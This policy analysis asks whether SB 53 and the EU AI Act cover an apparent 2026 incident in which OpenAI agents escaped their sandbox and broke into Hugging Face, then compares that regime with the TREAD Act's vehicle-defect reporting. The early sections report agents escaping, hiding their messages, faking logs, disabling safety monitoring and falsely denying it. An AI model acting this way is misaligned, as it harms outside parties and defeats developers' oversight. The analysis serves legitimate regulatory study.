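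The second condition is that the behaviour arose outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena, however, think the condition is arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill on a set target in a closed environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

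The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so a test of something else does not trigger the exclusion. The dates support it too, because the first messages between agents appeared during training in May, before the July evaluations began. KQED's reading would also leave a large gap in the law, since developers often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards during evaluations.

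The third condition, that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but note that most improvements in AI do the same. They think an event with limited financial damage and no physical injury is far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

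There is a respectable case that the breach showed a material increase in risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training, so it had presumably raised its estimate of the danger. But the law does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase. The breach probably did show a material increase compared with what OpenAI believed in June, though a theft of test answers shows a much smaller increase in the likelihood of a billion-dollar disaster.

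All three conditions must hold, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that, under the state definition, a developer has to determine whether an incident involved deception or reveals a greater risk before it owes a report. Nobody can tell either without investigating the incident, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

### What California officials decided

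Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The evidence about faked logs became public sixteen days later, when OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports. That evidence is relevant to the first condition but does little to settle whether the third was met.

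The office later told Mission Local that California did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. This describes the law correctly, since legislators deliberately narrowed its categories before passing it. The limit also makes sense for ordinary intrusions, because technology companies are attacked constantly. In this case, however, an AI company's own models attacked another company. A law could require reports of such attacks without covering every phishing email or stolen password.

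Politicians disagree about whether a broader law would have helped. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong, though unfinished. He later told Mission Local that the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the breach. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

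Even if the breach had been reportable, a report in July would have added little. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. On 21 July, OpenAI published more than the law requires a report to include.

A report would have been far more useful in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the episode was then a near miss, and no state law requires developers to report near misses. Even a broader duty might have failed, because reporting depends on the people who notice a problem telling the people who file the reports, and the leaders who ran the security response in early July had not heard of the agents' message board.

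### What outsiders learned, and from whom

The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face, and almost everything else from OpenAI or investigators it had invited. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so some officials heard from the company even though SB 53 did not require it.

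In July Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the first disclosures left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered several of them in its 37-page technical report of 26 August. It gave the date of the alert, acknowledged the late-May observations, and traced some of the behaviour to training, in which agents had increasingly tried to cheat and had received rewards for it.

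*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page outside account, came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

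OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed with OpenAI not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' work but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

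Outsiders therefore know a good deal about why the agents misbehaved and much less about why the company missed the signs. The agents' behaviour matters most to other developers, who may be training models with the same habits, while the company's handling of the warnings matters most to a regulator deciding whether anyone was negligent. A company that controls the terms of an inquiry has an obvious reason to let investigators study its agents but not its own conduct. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

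Governments had little success in getting more information. Members of Congress demanded key records, with meagre results, according to Mission Local. In August, a group of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item that cites Politico.

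### The lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that its public assurances about safe testing were misleading.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53 allows far larger penalties, but failing to report an event violates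 the law only if the event was reportable.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If so, even a state with the power to demand documents could not quickly get a full list of incidents.

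OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

### Other incidents in 2026

The problem appears to extend beyond OpenAI. In May 2026, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder. The study was a voluntary version of partly confidential reporting, since the companies gave METR extensive non-public information and METR published its findings.

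After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged incidents in which their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The company and the state may be counting different things, so the gap between these 19 cases and the 80 in the complaint does not prove concealment.

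The delay before outsiders learned of an incident varied widely, as these OpenAI cases show:

| Incident | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hijacked a German website | May | Reuters reported it months later |
| An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| An unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | By 20 July | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July |
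| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |
| Agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring | Shortly before October | OpenAI disclosed it in October |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The complaint against OpenAI refers to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, but doesn't name a country. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). California's SB 53 would not have required a report because nobody was hurt. Even if California had received one, the Australian government might not have seen it, since the law does not list foreign governments among those with whom officials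 may share reports.

A developer can also disclose an incident late because it discovered it late. After July, OpenAI searched its old records with better monitoring tools, and it may have found some of the earlier cases only then. The Hugging Face breach became public quickly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. Victims with weaker security may not notice an intrusion at all, and outsiders then depend on the developer to look for it and disclose it.

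The cases OpenAI disclosed in October fit the deception category better than the breach does. In two cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI was using these agents internally, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply, and a false denial to the developer is hard to describe as anything but deception. Only the condition about catastrophic risk is in serious doubt. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI reported the cases.

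### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

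If the EU's AI Act applies, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the breach was not reportable. The company signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI should have reported to the AI Office by 25 July. But the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, which may limit any penalty for what happened in July.

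The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not apply at all, because its research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. It seems to fit the internal model that drove the attack well, since OpenAI never intended to release that model. It would fit GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, less well if OpenAI had already released it in Europe.

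The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test met this description once the agents got onto the internet and attacked a working company, regardless of what OpenAI had planned. OpenAI could answer that it never set up a real-world test and that this limit on the exemption applies only to tests a developer intends to run. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the European duty to report would not cover incidents involving unreleased models, even when they harm someone outside the company.

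## How does early warning reporting under the TREAD Act work?

Before 2000, US carmakers had to report a safety defect only after judging for themselves how serious the problem was, a weakness shared by the deception category in California's AI law. Once a carmaker decided in good faith that a defect affected safety, it had to tell NHTSA and the vehicles' owners. Until then, it had to give the agency little more than copies of the bulletins about faults that it sent to dealers and owners. NHTSA's investigators looked for defects mainly in those bulletins and in drivers' complaints, according to the Federal Register (2009).

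When Firestone tyres began failing on Ford Explorers, nobody had sent NHTSA enough information to identify the defect. There were numerous deaths before the agency opened an investigation and Firestone recalled the tyres, according to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007). A Senate committee held a hearing on the recall on 12 September 2000. Its members questioned whether NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation was prepared to handle early signs of a defect, according to *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), by the Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation. The TREAD Act became law seven weeks later.

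### What Congress ordered

The TREAD Act added a subsection on early warning reporting, section 30166(m), to the vehicle safety law in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It required the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates this work to NHTSA, to issue a rule by 30 June 2002 making manufacturers report claims for deaths and serious injuries, totals for property damage, and recalls and similar campaigns. Congress also let NHTSA demand any other information that might help it identify safety defects. The agency used this power to require data on consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which now make up almost all of the reported volume.

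Manufacturers must report information to the regulator, including death claims, even when a protective order in a lawsuit restricts its disclosure. The order may still keep the details from the public.

Congress also limited what NHTSA could ask for. The agency may not require a company to keep or submit records of information the company does not have, or impose requirements that are "unduly burdensome". In judging burden, it must consider the company's cost of compliance and NHTSA's ability to use the information to find defects. On that wording, a shortage of analysts at NHTSA is an argument against collecting more data. The Act also required the agency's rule to specify how NHTSA would review the reports and to provide for periodic reviews of the rule itself.

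The reporting burden has been modest. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2025) estimates that early warning reports, bulletins and notices of foreign recalls together take manufacturers 51,327 hours a year and cost them $2.8 million in labour, an average of about $10,000 for each of the 273 companies that report.

### What manufacturers send

The agency issued its rule, *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), in July 2002. The rule is now Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and it requires carmakers to send six categories of data every quarter.

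| Data | What the company reports | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Vehicles built, by make, model and model year | Count |
| Deaths and injuries | Each incident identified in a claim, or in a notice that blames a possible defect | One record per incident |
| Property damage | Claims received, whatever the amount | Count |
| Consumer complaints | Complaints received | Count |
| Warranty claims | Claims paid, including goodwill repairs that the company did not owe | Count |
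| Field reports | Reports of failures and faults from staff, dealers and operators of vehicle fleets | Count, plus copies of most reports that did not come from dealers |

A claim can be a lawsuit or an insurer's demand for repayment. For each death or injury, the company reports the vehicle's identification number, the date, the state, the number of people killed or hurt, and the components that the claimant blames, but it does not describe what went wrong. It reports a death abroad only if the death is part of a claim against it and it sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the United States.

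Companies sort the counts by component. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) lists 25 categories for cars and other light vehicles, including steering, air bags, the fuel system and lane departure prevention. Fire and rollover have categories of their own. Each report covers ten model years, so a car model sold throughout that time can produce up to 1,000 separate counts a quarter (ten model years, 25 components and four types of count).

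The counts contain no information about individual cases, so NHTSA cannot trace one to a particular vehicle or event without asking the manufacturer for more, as the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) explains. A copy of a field report, by contrast, may contain a technician's account of what failed and why. NHTSA withholds the field reports and most of the counts from the public.

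The same part of the regulations also requires manufacturers to send NHTSA two kinds of information that are not early warning reports. They must send copies of their bulletins every month, a requirement older than the TREAD Act. They must also tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety recall abroad of a vehicle similar to one sold in the United States, a requirement the Act created.

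### Reporting before anyone has found a defect

Manufacturers must submit early warning reports even if no one has decided that a defect exists. A consumer complaint is any communication in which a customer expresses dissatisfaction with the product or alleges a defect, so a company must count a complaint even if it thinks the driver is mistaken. The definition of a field report also covers failures and performance problems "regardless of whether verified or assessed to be lacking in merit".

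Under the TREAD Act, a carmaker's clerk only has to recognise a complaint, a paid claim or a report and assign it to a component. This avoids the judgement about risk that makes California's deception category hard to apply.

Companies still have to use some judgement when choosing a component code. The Inspector General's auditors noted that a car may have more than 15,000 components, and that a company could file a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. A company need not count a problem that fits none of the codes, but it must report claims and notices of death or injury whatever component they involve.

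The rule also depends on what reaches the manufacturer. The reporting clock for a death starts when the company receives the claim or notice, and that can be years after the crash. A member of the public told NHTSA that trailer makers had failed to report seven fatal collisions in which vehicles had struck the sides of trailers. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gives the result of the agency's review:

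- Four of the trailers were too old for the rule to cover.
- In one case the agency found no evidence that anyone had sent the manufacturer a claim or notice.
- In another it could not identify the trailer well enough to tell.
- The last collision may have been reportable. It happened in 2017, but the lawsuit came about 27 months later.

### Who must report, and when

Only larger vehicle makers must file the full quarterly report. The 2002 rule set the threshold at 500 vehicles a year in a given category. In 2009 NHTSA raised it to 5,000 for light vehicles, motorcycles, trailers and most medium and heavy trucks, kept it at 500 for emergency vehicles, and lowered it to 100 for buses. CustomsMobile's *Reporting of Early Warning Information*, a copy of the regulations checked in January 2026, gives the same figures in its section headings for light vehicles, buses, emergency vehicles and medium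 and heavy trucks.

Every maker of child seats must report, whatever its size. Tyre makers report on each line of car, light truck or motorcycle tyres if they make or import at least 15,000 tyres in that line, but they do not have to report numbers of complaints or field reports. Smaller vehicle makers and most parts suppliers report only deaths. All manufacturers must keep the records behind their reports for five years.

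Companies have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report, up from 30 under the original rule. A complaint that arrives on the first day of a quarter may take five months to reach NHTSA, and then only as part of a total. That would be very slow for reporting an AI model that was attacking another company, but the quarterly counts are meant to reveal rising failure rates.

Analysts need a baseline to recognise a rising rate, so the rule also required a one-time report of warranty claims and field reports for the previous three years. NHTSA had planned to start regular reporting in April 2003, but its Office of Defects Investigation asked in a notice for historical data up to the end of June 2003, which suggests regular reporting began in July.

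The TREAD Act also raised the maximum penalties for breaking the vehicle safety law, including its reporting requirements, which had been $1,000 per violation and $800,000 for a related series of violations. Congress later raised them again, and since March 2016 they have been $21,000 and $105 million, before adjustments for inflation. NHTSA usually deals with an isolated omission by having the company correct it and explain how it will avoid a repeat. If the agency sees a pattern, it may open a formal investigation into the company's reporting.

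### How much data arrives

About 500 companies reported regularly between 2004 and 2006. The roughly 60 light-vehicle makers among them sent far more data than all the others combined. NHTSA published these rounded totals for the three years:

| Industry | Warranty claims | Consumer complaints | Field reports | Copies of field reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicles | 163 million | 9.5 million | 5.8 million | Over 500,000 |
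| Buses, medium and heavy vehicles | 8.6 million | 277,000 | 301,000 | 20,000 |
| Trailers | 1.3 million | 77,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Motorcycles | 889,000 | 41,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Child seats | 50,000, including complaints | Counted with warranty claims | 8,500 | 4,500 |
| Tyres | 1.3 million | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Light-vehicle makers alone paid nearly 150,000 warranty claims a day. Most of these claims had nothing to do with safety, since a warranty covers a rattling door as well as a failing brake. Field reports describe particular failures, but light-vehicle makers sent NHTSA copies of only about one in eleven. The rest were mostly dealers' reports, which companies only had to count.

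NHTSA now receives reports from about 273 companies a year. That number has fallen, probably in large part because of the higher 2009 thresholds, though the agency has also corrected an earlier overcount. Between 2021 and 2023, it received an average of 106,406 copies of field reports and 6,892 records of deaths and injuries in the United States each year.

### From a complaint to a recall

The following example is invented, including the car, the company and all their figures. It follows the steps the Inspector General described in 2015 and NHTSA's more recent account of how it ranks risks.

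On 10 January, a driver calls the maker of her 2024 Lark, a small car, to say that the engine stalled on a motorway. The cause is a loose connector in the fuel pump, but nobody knows that yet. The company must count the call as a complaint whether or not its staff believe her. An employee has to choose a component code for the stall, which could belong under the engine, the fuel system or the electrical system. He picks the fuel system.

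A dealer replaces the pump under warranty and sends the company a short note. The company adds the repair to its count of warranty claims and the note to its count of field reports. NHTSA will not receive the note, because it comes from a dealer. Later, one of the company's own engineers examines the pump from another stalled Lark and concludes in a written report that the connector was at fault. The company must send NHTSA a copy of that report.

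At the end of May the company files its data for the first quarter. It has built 60,000 Larks of that model year, and under the fuel system code it reports 45 complaints, 600 warranty claims and 80 field reports. The driver's call is one of the 45 complaints. The figures go into ARTEMIS, the database where NHTSA also stores recall details and complaints it receives directly from drivers.

An analyst runs statistical tests on the new counts, and the Lark stands out because it has ten warranty claims for every thousand cars, while similar models have two. The high rate could have an innocent explanation. If the company had offered every owner a new pump as a precaution, each replacement would have counted as a warranty claim, and NHTSA acknowledges that such campaigns often trigger its test for unusual figures. The analyst therefore looks for other evidence and finds the engineer's report,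 along with a dozen complaints to NHTSA from drivers whose Larks stalled in traffic.

She then asks the company for the documents behind the counts. Analysts rarely do this. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, they made an average of 23 such requests a year between 2006 and 2009, and only four a year between 2010 and 2014. Staff attributed the drop to their increased workload. In this case, she finds that 200 of the 600 repairs followed a stall while the car was moving.

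Meanwhile another Lark stalls, a lorry hits it, and the injured driver sues the manufacturer. The company must report this incident individually, with the car's identification number. NHTSA may then write to the company to ask for the claim, the police report, data from the car's crash recorder and the company's view of the cause. It sends such letters about every reported death but only some reported injuries (18 percent in 2021).

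NHTSA's staff next place the fault on a risk matrix, a grid that combines a hazard's severity and frequency. They also consider how many vehicles could have the fault and whether the failure rate is rising. Losing power in fast traffic is dangerous and the failure rate is high, so they draft a proposal to investigate. The heads of the investigating divisions review it and advise the director of the Office of Defects Investigation, who opens an investigation in October.

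The government can now inspect the company's records, issue subpoenas and require answers under oath. The following spring the company admits that the connector is a safety defect, notifies the owners and repairs the cars for free. It could have done so at any time, since its duty to recall defective vehicles does not depend on NHTSA. If it had refused, the agency could have ordered it to notify owners of the defect.

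### Proposed changes

In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to study how it could make better use of early warning data. The agency responded in May 2023 with 24 proposals. It had concluded that counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part of the system, and it wanted details of individual cases instead. Companies would send a separate record for each dealer field report and property damage claim, and would report only warranty claims and production figures as counts. They would report most individual cases monthly instead of quarterly, and cover vehicles up to 15 years old instead of ten.

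The most ambitious proposal would require certain manufacturers to send NHTSA, every two months, a list of the safety problems they are evaluating internally but have not declared to be defects. The current rule does not require this. In the invented case, NHTSA could have learned of the company's concern about the fuel pump without having to infer it from warranty claims.

Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, supports modernising the system but wants NHTSA to make any major revision through a formal change to the regulations. It considers many of the 24 proposals a substantial shift in policy. NHTSA had said it expected to go through rulemaking. In February 2025, the agency sought approval to continue collecting the data with the existing requirements unchanged.

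## How did the courts decide which early warning data stay secret?

The TREAD Act made clear what vehicle and tyre makers had to send NHTSA, but not who else could see it. Companies, consumer advocates and the agency argued over that question until 2008. The courts decided that the Act itself does not make early warning data secret, and that NHTSA may rule on whole categories of data instead of judging each company's request. None of the court rulings between 2006 and 2008 tested whether NHTSA had chosen the right categories.

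### One clause with two readings

The dispute was over one sentence of the Act, under the heading "Disclosure". It provides that none of the early warning information "shall be disclosed pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless the Secretary finds that releasing it would help carry out the Act's provisions on defect notices and recalls.

Section 30167(b), an older part of the vehicle safety law, requires the Secretary of Transportation to release information about a defect, even if nobody has asked for it, when she decides that release will help carry out those same provisions. Under the section's last sentence, this duty is in addition to FOIA's requirements.

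Read narrowly, the TREAD Act's clause limits only what the government releases under section 30167(b), and anyone may still request the data under FOIA. Read broadly, it bars anyone outside the government from seeing any early warning data until the Secretary makes the required finding. Most of the data have nothing to do with defects, so the Secretary could seldom make that finding, and nearly all the data would stay secret.

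NHTSA's Chief Counsel adopted the narrow reading in an internal memo dated 27 October 2000, after Congress passed the Act but five days before it became law. The memo, which NHTSA described in the Federal Register (2003), concluded that the agency should treat the new data like any other company submission, under FOIA's exemption for confidential business information.

### The two exemptions

FOIA has nine exemptions, and this dispute turned mainly on two of them.

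*Exemption 3* covers data that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. At the time of this dispute, that statute also had to leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify the types of material to withhold. If the TREAD Act's clause qualified, companies would not have to show that disclosure would hurt them.

*Exemption 4* covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that someone outside the government has supplied and that is "privileged or confidential". FOIA does not define "confidential". In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington supplied a test in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Under that test, information that a company had to submit was confidential if disclosure was likely to do either of two things:

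- impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future;
- cause substantial harm to the competitive position of whoever supplied it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide for federal agencies, the test had two branches because the court had inferred from FOIA's legislative history that Congress meant to protect both the suppliers of information and the agencies that collect it. A company had to show that it faced actual competition and would likely suffer substantial injury from disclosure, but not that any injury had already happened. Under later rulings, the wider public benefits of disclosure did not strengthen a requester's case.

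In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the same court made it easier to keep voluntary submissions secret. It held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The case concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry body had chosen to share with the commission. The court gave more weight to ensuring that the government kept receiving such information, because a company that shares by choice can also stop.

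NHTSA encountered the easier test when the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, sued for data the agency had requested from carmakers to help it write a new air bag rule. According to Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (I)*, the appeals court held that the data were confidential unless the group could rebut the companies' claim that they did not customarily disclose such data. The two sides then settled, and NHTSA agreed to release several categories of the data. Early warning reports, however, are compulsory, so companies had to meet the harder *National Parks* test to keep them secret.

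### NHTSA's first attempt

In April 2002, before finishing the early warning rule, NHTSA asked for comments on how to treat the data. It already used *class determinations*, which presumed that a whole category of submitted data was confidential. The proposal raised the possibility of similar presumptions for early warning data, either for or against confidentiality.

Most of the businesses that commented favoured the broad reading of the TREAD Act. The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented the tyre makers, explained that reading in the most detail. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then the carmakers' trade association, thought the clause created no exemption but argued that the exemptions for business information and for investigative records would each cover the data. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted almost all the data made public. It argued that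 competitors learn little from totals by make and model, and that reports of deaths and field reports bear directly on defects.

In its July 2003 decision, NHTSA rejected the broad reading and applied Exemption 4 category by category. It made counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports automatically confidential, along with copies of field reports and production figures for everything except light vehicles. A company that wanted to keep reports of deaths and injuries or counts of property damage claims secret still had to file its own request and justify it.

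In April 2004 NHTSA added two categories of confidential data. The first was tyre makers' lists of "common green" tyres, which have the same internal construction but may carry different brand names. The second was the last six characters of the vehicle identification number in death and injury reports. NHTSA protected these characters under Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy, because its staff had found that entering a full number in a widely available legal database could reveal the owner's name, address and date of birth.

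### The two rulings of 2006

Public Citizen sued in March 2004, shortly before those additions. It argued that only Congress could exempt whole categories of data from FOIA, that NHTSA had not given fair warning of its plan, and that the agency had not shown that the data met Exemption 4. The Rubber Manufacturers Association joined the case to argue for the broad reading. NHTSA had refused requests from some of the association's members to keep their death, injury and property damage data secret.

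In March 2006, Judge Richard Leon ruled partly in NHTSA's favour in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta*. He held that the agency could make confidentiality rules for whole categories of data. The Supreme Court had already allowed the Justice Department to treat all criminal record sheets as private, because the balance of interests in such cases nearly always favours the same side. More than 300 manufacturers had filed early warning reports in the first reporting period, and Leon accepted that reviewing each company's claims would take staff away from analysing the data. He also rejected the argument that NHTSA had invented a new exemption, since it had only applied existing ones.

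But Leon sent the rule back because of how NHTSA had made it. The agency had proposed presumptions that a company or a critic could contest, but then adopted binding categories instead. An agency must give the public a fair chance to comment on what it intends to do, and Leon called the change a "switcheroo". Because he decided the case on that ground, he did not consider whether the data met the *National Parks* test.

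In July 2006, at the tyre makers' request, he also ruled on their own claim. He held that the TREAD Act's clause did not qualify under Exemption 3, because it neither set particular criteria for withholding data nor referred to particular types of data to withhold. Public Citizen announced that information about crashes must now be released, but the tyre makers appealed and NHTSA continued to withhold it.

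### The replacement rule of 2007

NHTSA started again in October 2006, openly proposing binding categories and taking comments on them. A year later it adopted a rule that protected the same data as before, but justified it at much greater length.

NHTSA first explained why it wanted categories. If nearly all of the roughly 500 companies that filed every quarter requested confidentiality each time, the agency would receive about 2,000 requests a year, on top of the roughly 450 it already handled on other subjects. Staff would have to log, analyse and answer each one, then deal with appeals. Because NHTSA withholds information until it has ruled on a request, a backlog would also delay the release of data that did not qualify for confidentiality.

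The figure of 2,000 a year is NHTSA's projection. The agency expected the work to become routine, with companies repeating whatever had succeeded the quarter before. That repetition supports NHTSA's case, since there is little point in deciding the same question 2,000 times. Presumptions would not have helped, because each company would still have had to file a request.

#### Would disclosure help competitors?

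General Motors gave the clearest account of how disclosure could harm a company. In its example, a supplier offers several carmakers a newly designed part. Any of them can take it apart and test it, but no test reproduces hundreds of thousands of miles on the road. The first company to install the part finds out whether it fails. If NHTSA published that company's complaints and warranty claims by component, its rivals would find out too, without having taken the risk.

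Warranty claims also indicate costs. The Alliance pointed out that independent parts makers compete with carmakers for repairs once warranties expire, in a market it valued at $197 billion in 2005. It said detailed warranty data would show these companies which parts to make. Truck makers argued that production figures would also help competitors. A company deciding whether to offer a petrol engine could look up how many its competitors had built and learn what customers wanted without paying for market research.

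Public Citizen replied that NHTSA had released production figures for light vehicles for years with no evidence of harm, and that totals alone reveal nothing about a company's plans. NHTSA had also released some complaint and warranty figures during defect investigations. The agency answered that an investigation concerns a particular problem in a few models, while the quarterly data cover every model and every major system, which allows comparisons across the whole industry.

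Quality Control Systems, another commenter from outside the industry, argued that if competitors could use field reports to avoid each other's mistakes, fewer people would be hurt or lose money, and that preventing such harm is NHTSA's job. The agency replied that Exemption 4 left no room to weigh such benefits. That was sound under the case law of the time, but it did not answer the policy objection, because part of the competitive advantage that the rule protects is knowledge of which parts fail.

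#### Would disclosure reduce what companies report?

Publishing data could impair the government's access to such data even when companies must hand it over. NHTSA cannot demand records that a company does not have, so how much it receives depends on how much companies choose to collect.

Carmakers decide how many phone lines to open for complaints and whether to pay for repairs after a warranty has run out. In 2007 Hyundai covered its engines and transmissions for ten years or 100,000 miles, while Ford's warranty generally lasted three years or 36,000 miles. A company with a more generous warranty pays more claims, so its cars could look less reliable in a published table. NHTSA expected companies to respond to publication by tightening their warranties and collecting fewer complaints, which would have left the agency with less data and customers with worse coverage.

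Public Citizen argued that this was speculative because companies need complaints to run their businesses and competition forces them to offer good warranties. NHTSA conceded that companies would not stop collecting complaints altogether. To judge how much collection might fall, it relied mainly on predictions from the companies, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

The argument is more convincing for field reports, which NHTSA had often found "technically rich". Trailer maker Utility warned that plaintiffs could use the reports to help bring lawsuits, and that companies would respond by writing fewer and vaguer ones. Disclosure need not stop a company from counting complaints honestly, but an engineer may well write a report differently if lawyers and journalists will read it.

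NHTSA also argued that the public would lose little, because the data "are not safety data" and the vast majority do not indicate a defect. Yet in the same rule, the agency described warranty claims as a critical source for finding defects. Both statements can be true if patterns across many claims reveal defects that individual claims do not. But outsiders can look for patterns too, and the agency's reasoning does not explain why only its own analysts should be able to do so.

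The critics weakened their case. Public Citizen filed its comments almost a month late, and NHTSA repeatedly observed that no critic had offered facts to rebut the companies' specific accounts of harm.

### The appeals court reads the clause

A unanimous three-judge panel decided the tyre makers' appeal, *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association*, on 22 July 2008. Garland (2008), writing for the panel, upheld the narrow reading because the clause included the words "pursuant to section 30167(b)". He wrote that the clause might well have qualified under Exemption 3 if it had barred disclosure without those words. As written, it limited only the releases that section 30167(b) requires, and that section expressly leaves FOIA's own requirements in place.

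He contrasted the TREAD Act with the Consumer Product Safety Act, which restricts the "public disclosure of any information" that a different agency obtains under it. The Supreme Court had held in 1980 that those words also covered FOIA requests. Congress used no such general language in the TREAD Act.

The tyre makers' best argument was that the narrow reading made the clause redundant. Section 30167(b) already required disclosure only of information that the Secretary decided would help with recalls. Courts generally try to give each part of a statute some effect, so the tyre makers argued that Congress must have repeated the condition to bar every other way of obtaining the data.

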